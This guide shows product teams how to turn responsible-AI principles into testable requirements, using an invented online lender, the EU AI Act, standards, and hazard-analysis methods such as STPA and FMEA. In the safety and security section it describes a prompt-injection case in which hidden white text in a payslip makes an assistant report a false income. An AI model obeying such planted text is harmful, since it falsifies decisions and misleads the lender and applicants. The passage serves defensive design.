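# Responsible AI requirements for product teams: safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability

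## What a responsible-AI requirement is

A responsible-AI requirement is a testable statement of what must be true when people use a product that contains artificial intelligence (AI), so that the product does not harm them, leak or misuse their data, treat some groups unfairly, yield to attackers, or make decisions that nobody can account for. Responsible AI is the umbrella term for these concerns, which organisations list differently. Microsoft names six principles, Google seven, and the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines seven key requirements. The chapter *Responsible Engineering* in Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) cites the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which counted 173 sets of ethics guidelines. All of them call in some form for transparency, equal treatment, accountability and safety.

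Such agreement commits a product team to very little, because the team cannot test whether its product satisfies the word "fairness". Teams can turn a principle into something testable by borrowing from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that covers finding out and writing down what a product has to achieve.

### An invented lending product

An invented lender, used here as an example, offers personal loans online. Its service contains two AI components. A scoring model uses the figures in a loan application to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay. An assistant, built on a language model (a system that produces text in response to text), reads the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload and answers customers' questions. The rest is ordinary software: the application form, the rule that turns a score into an approval, a refusal or a referral,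 the letters to customers, the database and its logs. Loan officers look at the referred cases.

The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The groups differ in some trait, such as ethnic origin. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month. These and all other figures about the lender are invented.

### Requirement, assumption and specification

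Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. This is a requirement because it concerns visitors and money, and one can state it without mentioning a computer. However, the turnstile's computer cannot directly detect an entry. It receives signals when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier.

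What closes the gap is knowledge about turnstiles. Each entry needs a push of its own, so entries never exceed pushes, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The programmer can therefore work to a different statement: keep the barrier locked whenever pushes equal coins. Pushes then never exceed coins, and

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

which is what the zoo wanted. The programmer's statement is a specification. It mentions only signals that the machine receives or sends, and the machine can obey it without any knowledge of the future. The facts about turnstiles are assumptions. If a child climbs over the barrier, one of them is false and the requirement fails, although the program has no bug.

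Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, put the general rule in one line. With A for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, it reads

A, S ⊢ R

meaning that R must follow from A and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson's own letter for the assumptions is E, for environment.) R is a wish. A is a claim about how things are whatever the software does, and Jackson adds that it has to describe the world as it will be after the product arrives, because people change their habits around a new system. A second condition, easy to confuse with the rule itself, is that the finished program must match S. A mismatch there is what programmers call a bug.

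The textbook's chapter *Gathering Requirements* illustrates a false assumption with Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The requirement was sound: no reverse thrust while the plane is in the air. The software had no direct evidence of being in the air, so its designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind neither held for several seconds after touchdown. The software blocked the thrust reversers, exactly as its specification demanded. Kästner's view is that developers spend most of their effort on bugs, while wrong assumptions cause more of the trouble in safety, security and fairness. That is an experienced engineer's judgement and not a count, but the same thing happens easily enough at the lender:

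- Requirement: the lender does not refuse an applicant whose chance of repaying is 80 in 100 or better.
- Specification: the model puts out the repayment rate of past borrowers with the same figures, and the software refuses anyone below 80 in 100.
- Assumption: the number in the field "monthly income" is the applicant's monthly income.

An applicant who is paid every two weeks copies 1,500 from the latest payslip into the form's income field. With 26 paydays a year, this person earns 3,250 a month. Suppose past borrowers with a monthly income of 1,500 repaid in 70 cases out of 100, and those with 3,250 in 92. The model predicts 70 out of 100, which is correct for the figure it received, and the lender rejects an applicant who would probably have repaid. Accuracy tests will not reveal the fault if the staff who prepared the test data converted every income to a monthly one. If fortnightly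 pay is more common in group B, the same form field also creates a fairness problem.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to machine learning and sorts the possible repairs by the letter they change. The lender could change the specification, so that applicants state on the form how often they get paid. It could narrow the assumption, offering the automatic route only to people with monthly pay and sending the rest to a loan officer. Or it could restate the requirement, which makes the logic work again at once but may not help the person the lender refused, so the lender needs a better reason for it than convenience.

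They find such failures by systematically varying the conditions and seeing where the requirement is no longer met. In a driving simulator, an automatic braking system failed for child pedestrians, for people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. They treated extreme fog as a sign that nobody had said clearly where the system was meant to operate. They do not claim that the search is complete. It covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list, so a lender's search would find a problem with pay frequency only if pay frequency were on the list.

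### Why a learned model has no full specification

The lender's software also calculates monthly instalments from a known formula, and any output that departs from that formula is wrong. Nobody can write down a formula for who will repay a loan, so the lender uses machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a function to past cases. The data scientist can measure how often the function is right on cases that were not used in training, but has no complete description of correct behaviour to check it against.

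Even the word "mistake" is hard to define. Of 100 applicants with a score of 92, about eight will default even though the score was accurate. Other errors are clear, such as an assistant quoting the wrong interest rate. Doing so in one conversation out of 1,000 would be a good record by most standards, but 50 customers a month would still get a wrong rate.

The chapter *From Models to Systems* advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable function and to design the rest of the product to handle its mistakes. Its example, from the engineer Geoff Hulten, is a toaster that uses a model to choose the toasting time. A better model burns less toast, but no amount of training data rules out a prediction long enough to start a fire. Engineers can guard against that with a few lines of ordinary code that cap the time, a temperature sensor that stops the heating, or a thermal fuse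 that costs almost nothing. These safeguards prevent a fire, but the toaster will still burn some toast.

There is some dispute about how much a team can write down before it builds anything. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the problem that the surroundings of many AI systems are too varied for a conventional requirements document. It proposes describing which objects occur in those surroundings and how their features are statistically related, then drawing test cases from that description. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), specifications for products built on language models increasingly take a form that a computer can run: reference datasets, scoring rules and thresholds. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners who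 build agents, which are language-model systems that use software tools on a person's behalf. These teams repeatedly scoped the need, built the agent, watched what it did and revised their requirements.

Kästner thinks that machine learning changes little about requirements work in general, though he too says that requirements rarely stay fixed. The two positions are closer once requirements are distinguished from specifications. Much of what teams can learn only by building belongs to the specification, such as how to word the assistant's instructions so that it stops guessing at interest rates. The lender can know the requirement, that customers must not receive false rates, on the first day. The interviews do not settle the matter, because they record how teams work (26 of the 36 people were software developers or engineers) and not whether more thought in advance would have made the products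 safer. A runnable test set does not remove assumptions either, and it adds the assumption that the test cases resemble what customers will actually send.

### Quality requirements and the five concerns

Engineers separate what a product does from how well it does it. "The assistant answers questions about an existing loan" describes a function. A quality requirement, which older books call non-functional, describes how well or how safely the product must perform its functions. Most responsible-AI requirements are quality requirements, and each needs a measure and a limit before anyone can test it.

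Safety means that the product does not harm people through its own errors or through ordinary use. For a lender, the harm is mostly financial, such as a loan that someone cannot afford or a missed payment after wrong advice. Security means that the product withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

Safety and security failures can look identical from outside. Suppose the assistant reports an income of 5,000 from a payslip that shows 3,000. If a blurred scan caused the misreading, it is a safety failure. If the applicant hid a line of white text in the file telling the assistant to report 5,000, it is a security failure. In this attack, called prompt injection, a language model mistakes text placed in its input for an instruction. An error rate from a sample of ordinary payslips predicts how often accidental misreadings will happen, but it does not predict attacks, because the attacker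 chooses the payslip, and wording that works once may well work again.

Privacy means that the product collects, uses and reveals personal data only as the law allows and as the people concerned could reasonably expect. Fairness means that the product does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to; it can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Explainability means that people who have to act on, check or contest a decision can find out why it was made. Kästner groups the concerns a little differently, putting security and privacy under one heading and treating explainability as a technical means to accountability. Separating privacy from security is useful in practice because a lender can secure its database perfectly and still hold data it should not have collected.

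### Why the whole product counts

Data scientists tend to look for these qualities in the model. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, asked ten practitioners whether their quality requirements applied to the data, the model or the whole system. One said they applied only to the machine-learning part. That view is risky, as the applicant with fortnightly pay illustrates, though ten interviews are too few to establish how common it is.

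The lender can leave the scoring model as it is and change one screen. In the old version, the applicant types 1,500, presses "send" and receives a refusal. In the new version, the applicant sees a line before sending: "This comes to 18,000 a year. Is that right?" Someone who earns 39,000 a year will probably notice the error. The applicant corrects the figure to 3,250, the same model puts out 92 instead of 70, and the lender approves the loan. Some people will click through without reading, so the lender would have to measure how much the screen helps. Changing the model could not have helped this applicant, because the model never received the right number.

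Fairness, privacy, security and explainability also depend on the surrounding product. Equal scores do little for group B if loan officers overrule approvals for its members more often. Even if the assistant never reveals a customer's data in conversation, a log file may keep every payslip where all staff can open it. Hidden instructions in a document can do much more damage if the assistant can alter an application than if it can only draft replies. A precise explanation of a score doesn't help an applicant if the refusal letter omits it.

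Accuracy is a poor measure of a product's quality, even in commercial terms. *From Models to Systems* recounts that at the hotel site Booking.com, more accurate models of travellers' preferences did not reliably raise sales and sometimes lowered them. This is one company's experience and concerns bookings rather than harm, but it shows the same gap between a model's score and its effect on people.

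### Who does the work, and in what order

No single profession can fill in all three letters of the rule. The product manager decides what the product is for and is responsible for the requirements. A lawyer knows which requirements the law imposes. The domain expert, here an experienced loan officer, knows whether the assumptions are true. The data scientist trains the model and measures its errors, and the software engineer specifies and builds the rest of the system, including the safeguards. The fault with fortnightly pay could go unnoticed for months, even among competent people, because the loan officer knew how applicants get paid, the engineer labelled the form field, the data scientist used the numbers, and nobody had written the assumption down where the others would see it. Zhou and Kästner (2021), with Nadia Nahar and Grace Lewis, interviewed 45 people who work on products with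 machine-learning components and describe collaboration between such roles as a major hurdle.

The work runs in this order, although a failed test will often send the team back to an earlier step:

1. Find the legal duties and standards that apply.
2. Find out who could be harmed, and how.
3. Write requirements with measures and limits, and record the assumptions behind them.
4. Work out the requirements for safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability.
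5. Resolve the conflicts between them.
6. Test the whole product against them.
7. Decide on release, then keep checking that the requirements and the assumptions still hold.

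## Finding the legal duties and standards that apply

A product team can work out most of its legal duties from three facts: what the product is for, where people will use it, and whether the company makes the AI system or only uses one. A lawyer then classifies each AI component and lists the duties for that class. The purpose comes first because the same model can fall into different classes depending on how it is used. For example, a lender has few duties for a model that predicts repayment if it uses the model to plan next year's cash flow, but many if the model helps decide who gets a loan.

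The invented lender works in the European Union, so the main law on its list is the AI Act of 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's duties and most of the dates that matter here. Data protection law and consumer credit law also apply.

### Classifying the two components

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a system for internal use is also a provider, which firms that don't sell software can easily overlook. The lender is both provider and deployer of its scoring model.

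Annex III of the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Credit scoring profiles people, so the scoring model is high-risk.

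The assistant is harder to classify because the duties depend on what it is doing. When it answers questions about interest rates, the main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are dealing with a machine. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that this duty would still start in August 2026. When the assistant copies an income from a payslip into the credit assessment, it does part of the high-risk work. The lender could argue that copying is too narrow a task to count as high-risk, but it would then have to document its reasons before release and register the system. It decides against this because a misread income changes the score. If the lender separated the payslip reader from the chat, the heavier duties would not apply to the chat.

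These duties still apply when the lender buys a component. If the lender buys a finished assistant and uses it in credit assessment, the lender becomes its provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the vendor must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The team should check for that exclusion before signing the contract.

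### What the Act requires of a high-risk product

| Article | Duty of the provider | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life; test against measures and limits chosen beforehand | Wrongful refusals and unaffordable loans are on the risk list before training starts |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for bias, and state what the data are supposed to measure | A note explains what applicants type into "monthly income" |
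| 11, documentation | Keep a technical file from which an authority can check compliance | The file describes the model, its tests and its known limits |
| 12, logging | Make the system record events automatically | Each score has a time, a model version and its inputs |
| 13, information for users | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output | Loan officers learn that a score of 92 still means about eight defaults in 100 |
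| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it | An officer can reverse a refusal and has time to read the case |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it | Hidden text in a payslip does not change the reported income |
| 17, quality management | Run written procedures, with named people responsible, that keep the other duties going | One person answers for each line of the duty list |

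Article 10 bears directly on the applicant with fortnightly pay, because it requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure.

Articles 9 to 15 cover the product, and Article 17 covers the quality management system of the organisation behind it. The amended Article 17 lets a small company run a simpler quality management system if it keeps the same level of protection. A regulated financial institution can meet much of Article 17 through the governance rules it already follows, but it must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

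As a deployer, the lender must also follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision. Before first use, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, and it may now reuse parts of its data protection assessment to do so. The lender checks the scoring model's compliance itself and signs a declaration, because among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need approval from an outside body.

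### When the duties start

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the lender's use. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

A system already in service on the starting date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could in theory release its model in 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid those duties for years. However, credit models lose accuracy as the economy changes, and a new data source or a new role for the assistant could end the exemption. A team that intends to improve its product should plan to comply by December 2027.

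### How a harmonised standard helps

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised" in the full legal sense, and a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the provider meets the duties the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Providers can use another method, but then they have to show that it meets those duties.

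The first such standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission published the reference on 14 October. An annex defines which requirements the presumption covers. In the October draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the presumption covers most of Article 17, as well as the monitoring of products after release and the basic duty to keep a technical file. It does not cover the Act's requirements on data, logging, human oversight or accuracy. The annex's entry on risk management applies only if the provider's risk system satisfies Article 9 by other means.

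The standards that would fill these gaps are still drafts:

- Risk: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, numbered prEN 18228, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027. The German body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 11 November.
- Cybersecurity: CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) entered the comment stage on 7 May.
- Logging: CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) followed on 28 May.
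- Transparency, human oversight and bias: Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists all three as under development.

For now, the lender can use the drafts as checklists, but following them does not give it a presumption of conformity. It has to justify its own measures for Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 with evidence.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

A standard has legal effects once it is cited in the Official Journal, and the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. Experts sent by national standards bodies, rather than legislators, draft these standards. Reading a draft can cost money. DIN, for example, charges from €173.40 for the draft standard on risk.

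The argument intensified in October 2025, when the standards organisations decided to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the final vote, leaving comments from that stage for the next version. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that all national members and stakeholders can still take part in the comment stage. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the drafting committee worried about consensus, and that critics disliked the smaller drafting group.

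Someone also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, after asking the Commission which transparency rules bind the standards organisations and how varied the committee's experts are. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

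The critics have a point about timing, because outsiders see a nearly finished text, and on the fast track even a good objection may not change the first edition. The standards may still be good, and a slower process would have left companies without any for longer. A team that adopts a first edition should expect a second one soon and record which edition it followed.

### From "appropriate" accuracy to a testable requirement

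Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, and neither do the standards, so the team has to set its own. The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to translate legal duties into requirements that are complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflict, and to set numerical limits or other verifiable measures for their tests. The draft standard on risk requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level.

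The lender first has to decide what "accuracy" should mean. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure here. If 90 of every 100 past borrowers repaid, a program that predicts repayment for everybody is right 90% of the time and tells the lender nothing. The lender refuses applicants below 80, so errors close to 80 do the most damage. It therefore writes:

*Of the borrowers who received a score from 80 to 84, between 79 and 85 in 100 make all their payments in the first year. The lender checks this once a year, separately for groups A and B, on at least 1,000 loans in each group, with incomes as the applicants typed them.*

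A test can prove this wrong. The last phrase lets the test catch the error with fortnightly pay. The test also needs a large enough sample. If the true repayment rate is 82 in 100, in the middle of the permitted range, a test on 1,000 loans would still give a result outside the range by chance about once in 80 checks. With 100 loans, this would happen more than a third of the time, and the team would soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

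The requirement covers only people who received a loan, which is a large gap because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of people who score just below 80 and accept some extra losses, or have loan officers re-examine some of the refusals. The Act does not require either.

It also does not settle whether a margin of three points either way is tight enough, or whether a borrower who pays on time by skipping meals counts as a success. The team has to make these judgements and defend them, for example by comparing the model with the loan officers' past record or with other available models. It should record the article, the reason for the limit and the person who approved it next to the requirement, because an authority that questions whether the limit is "appropriate" will ask for the reasoning.

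### Voluntary frameworks and American rules

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the setting and the possible harms), measure, and manage (act on the results). It is a good source of questions for a team that has no process yet. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with EU law.

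ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. The European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management the Act requires, so it requested a separate European standard, EN 18286. A certified company can still reuse many of its procedures, because the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

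The United States has no general federal AI statute comparable to the Act. An American lender is mainly subject to older laws that apply whatever technology it uses, above all the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to reasons. States have added their own rules, which are still changing. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 that covered lending decisions, but postponed it in 2025 before any lender had to comply. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also list lending and require compliance by 1 January 2027, but they exempt data that federal financial privacy law already covers. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the duties stand until a court or a legislature changes them. A lawyer should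 put a date beside every state rule on the list and check each rule again before release.

### Mistaking a certificate for a test result

This step goes wrong when a company treats compliance with a management standard as proof that its product works properly. Suppose the lender holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows EN 18286. The auditor found a data procedure, a named owner and minutes of the review meetings, but the system still wrongly refuses the applicant who is paid fortnightly. The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 doesn't help the lender, because it covers Article 17 of the AI Act (quality management) and the failure falls under Articles 10 (data governance) and 15 (accuracy and robustness).

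Management systems have some effect on behaviour. A working complaints procedure, for example, gets a refused applicant's letter to somebody who can change the form. But an audit of procedures cannot show how often the product is wrong, so for each requirement on the product, the duty list needs both the document that describes the measure and a result showing that it works. For human oversight, the document might state that loan officers can reverse a refusal. The lender could test this by slipping 200 wrongful refusals from old, closed cases into the officers' queue and counting the corrections. If the officers correct only 20, the lender has to change the screen, the training or the time allowed per case, even though its procedure passed the audit.

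## Finding out who could be harmed and how

The AI Act requires the lender to find the risks its product poses, but no law can list them in advance, because they depend on what the product does and whom it affects. Requirements engineers use the term "elicitation" for finding out what the requirements are. To elicit requirements for preventing harm, a team can write four lists: the people the product affects, what each of them could lose, the hazards that lead to those losses, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.

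A hazard is a state of the product that can lead to harm under some conditions. An example is "the scoring model receives a fortnightly income as a monthly one". Reversing this hazard gives the constraint "every income that reaches the scoring model covers one month". A constraint is a draft requirement that still needs a measure and a limit to make it testable.

A team that looks for harms by starting with the model will mostly list wrong predictions. Starting with the people who could be affected also reveals harms that occur when every prediction is right, such as a loss of privacy because all staff can open a log file.

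### People who never use the product

The lender's first list will probably contain applicants, borrowers and loan officers, but people who never open the website are easier to forget. A bank statement records payments to and from others, so the assistant also receives information about the applicant's partner, landlord and perhaps therapist. A child may live in a household that has taken on a loan it cannot afford. A fraudster who uploads a stolen payslip can leave its owner in debt to a company they have never heard of. People who give up because the form does not work with their screen reader never appear in the lender's data.

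For each person on the list, the team asks what that person values and how the product could take it away. The partner may want to keep a medical treatment private. A loan officer who has to clear 80 cases a day may have no time to use their own judgement, and then take the blame for a bad decision.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems such as aircraft. It is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. The refusal of the applicant who is paid fortnightly is an accident of this kind.

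**Step 1 is to define the purpose of the analysis.** The team lists losses, hazards and constraints, and draws a boundary around what it can control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, illustrate the boundary with roofers, who can put a fence round the roof they are repairing but not round the neighbour's. Similarly, the lender can change its form but not how often employers pay. They also point out that people dispute which effects of AI count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. A finance director may see a refusal as ordinary business, while the applicant may see it as a disaster. At this stage the team can list both views, since adding a line takes little effort.

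**In step 2, the team models the control structure** by drawing a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions. It influences something through control actions and receives feedback on the result. The lender's software approves, refuses or refers applications, loan officers can overrule it, and data scientists change the model. The diagram shows that the data scientists get feedback on approvals from repayment records but none on refused applicants.

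**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the team asks how it could lead to a hazard. The handbook for STPA groups the possibilities into four types, which Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, split into a checklist of six. Suppose the lender's software refers an application to a loan officer whenever the income on the form differs from the income on the payslip:

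- Absent: the form and the payslip both show 1,500, so the software does not refer the case, although the payslip covers only two weeks.
- Wrong: the assistant misreads a payslip, the software refers a correct application, and the officer trusts the misreading.
- Mistimed: the case reaches the officer after the refusal letter has gone out.
- Out of order: the software refers the case before the applicant has uploaded the second payslip, and the officer decides without it.
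- Too long: the case waits for five weeks, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.
- Stopped early: the software clears the queue at the end of the month and treats unread cases as refused.

The first entry is the useful one. A check that compares the form with the payslip would miss the applicant who needs it, even though it seems like a way to correct wrong incomes.

**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** The team asks why each unsafe control action might occur. Here, the engineer who wrote the check assumed that payslips are monthly. Customer service receives complaints about refusals but cannot pass them to the engineers, so the error goes uncorrected. The team could have the assistant read the pay period as well as the amount, and give customer service a way to send complaints to the engineers. It then repeats the analysis with these safeguards in the diagram, because they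 can fail too. For example, the first would fail if a payslip did not state its pay period.

### A worked case: the trail assistant

Hong and colleagues tried the method on a product that few people would call dangerous, an assistant inside ChatGPT that looks up outdoor trails in a database and writes recommendations. At each step of the method, the language model GPT-4o proposed entries and people reviewed them.

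They listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails, and 145 losses. The model derived 1,159 hazards from these losses in a few minutes, for less than 2 dollars. It then helped to merge similar hazards into 50 distinct ones, while a person decided how fine the distinctions should be. One of the 50 was that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues write that they would not have anticipated hazards like this one without a systematic analysis.

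They designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. One safeguard was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant. When they ran the checklist on their own design, they noticed that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard, or keep looking after repeated false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for removing false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator every month. This result is more persuasive than the 1,159 hazards, because an unwatched dashboard is a common failure that is easy to prevent.

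This position paper makes a fair case that a team can apply the procedure to an everyday product and identify plausible hazards for little money. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show that STPA finds more than the same people would have found in an afternoon's discussion. Nobody compared the list with harms that later occurred. Some entries are doubtful as hazards. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing remedy, not a dangerous state. The 2 dollar cost covers only the model's part in deriving the hazards, not the hours people spent reading them.

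### What other methods find and what they cost

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works up to the effects of their failures. For each component or step, the team lists the ways it can fail, along with each failure's effect, cause and means of detection. The team then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. FMEA suits failures confined to one component or step, such as the assistant misreading a blurred payslip.

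*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. Both revealed that a filter for removing non-English text could also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team setting the filter rules might deliver them too late, because the FMEA covered the filtering steps but not the interactions between teams. Each analysis of one part of the product took 10 to 12 hours, on top of workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

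In an older experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested the methods separately. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, choosing from STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which traces a known failure back to combinations of causes. Of all the safety requirements that the groups reported, 44% came from STPA, 33% from FMEA and 23% from fault trees. STPA took 116 minutes on average, FMEA 94 and fault trees 88, so STPA produced only slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. The comparison is based on nine group sessions with near-beginners, and none of the three systems contained a learned model.

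A full analysis takes far more than two hours. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers at Google spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, but avoiding one outage at that scale could pay for the work.

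Impact-assessment templates are forms for recording who a product affects and how. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment is a legally required version. Templates take little effort, and people can complete them without thinking. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed an organisation where a data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template, and one team filled in its assessment afterwards purely to show clients that it had complied.

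They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, who completed two parts of Microsoft's template for their own projects. In the first part, without help, participants listed about 1.4 harms on average. In the second, they read invented stories of harm written by a language model, either plain or vivid. One vivid story described a maintenance model that neglected a building's accessible lift because only one employee used it. People with vivid stories spent 16.6 minutes on the task and found 1.38 new categories of harm on average, compared with 8.3 minutes and 0.31 for people with plain ones. The researchers assigned the story type at random, so this comparison is reasonably sound for a small study. How much any story helps compared with none is less clear, because the task without stories always came first. Finding more categories of harm also doesn't necessarily mean finding more important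 ones.

Evidence on the templates themselves is more limited. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students try three templates on imagined products and found preliminary signs that the exercise changes how people see the risks. This doesn't establish whether people find more risks.

Brainstorming takes an hour and mostly produces worries that the people in the room already have. Interviews take longer to arrange, but they provide knowledge that nobody in the company has. Someone who is paid fortnightly could have pointed out the problem with the form within minutes. The artists Rismani and colleagues consulted cared about access to artistic tools and about their own reputations, and the analysts added both to their list of losses. However, affected people cannot report on parts of the product they never see, such as its logs.

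There seems to be no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that compares these methods on the same AI product, so the choice depends on what each is designed to find. The lender could use interviews to build its lists of people and losses, STPA to analyse the service as a whole, and FMEA to analyse the payslip reader. It could then record the results in whatever template the law or the company requires. To cover deliberate attacks, it also needs threat modelling, which starts from what an attacker wants.

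### Language models as a source of hazards

Language models quickly do the tedious work of proposing hazards. The objections are that they list more hazards than anyone will read, that a long list looks complete when it is not, and that the models make mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis soon became unmanageable, and they warn against relying on the model for judgement.

Accuracy has improved since two earlier studies found that about half or fewer of the models' suggestions for STPA were correct. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o analysed an aircraft braking system, and reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. The second figure is too high because the prompt also listed hazards from other systems, and reviewers marked as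 useful all 22 scenarios that dealt with those, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The braking example also comes from the published STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

Ratings like these cannot show what a model left out. Comparing its output with experts' lists is a better test of whether models add anything. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in radiotherapy planning software that two earlier expert analyses had missed. Using four models, they collected 190 candidates, then discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Three of these scored above the threshold for high risk, and all three involved unclear responsibility, such as staff skipping a check because they assume the software has done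 it. This is a real gain, although no comparison group of experts spent the same extra time without a model. The models were much worse at scoring, giving an average severity of 7.3 where the experts gave 4.1.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) responded to the objection about the tool's own mistakes in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* by applying STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. They found hazards such as a tampered product description that steers the analysis and a report released with known errors. Their main safeguard is ordinary code that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of failure. The model has to fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip any. They also gave the model detailed instructions, such as to make every constraint measurable and not to invent standards. On 20 requests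 designed to provoke mistakes, these instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

This reply deals with skipped entries but not with missing controllers. The model still proposes the controllers, so any controller it leaves out gets no entries. With the same instructions and settings, four models' lists for the same system ranged from 48 to 248 unsafe control actions. Safety engineers have not yet scored the results independently, so nobody knows how many of the 248 are useful.

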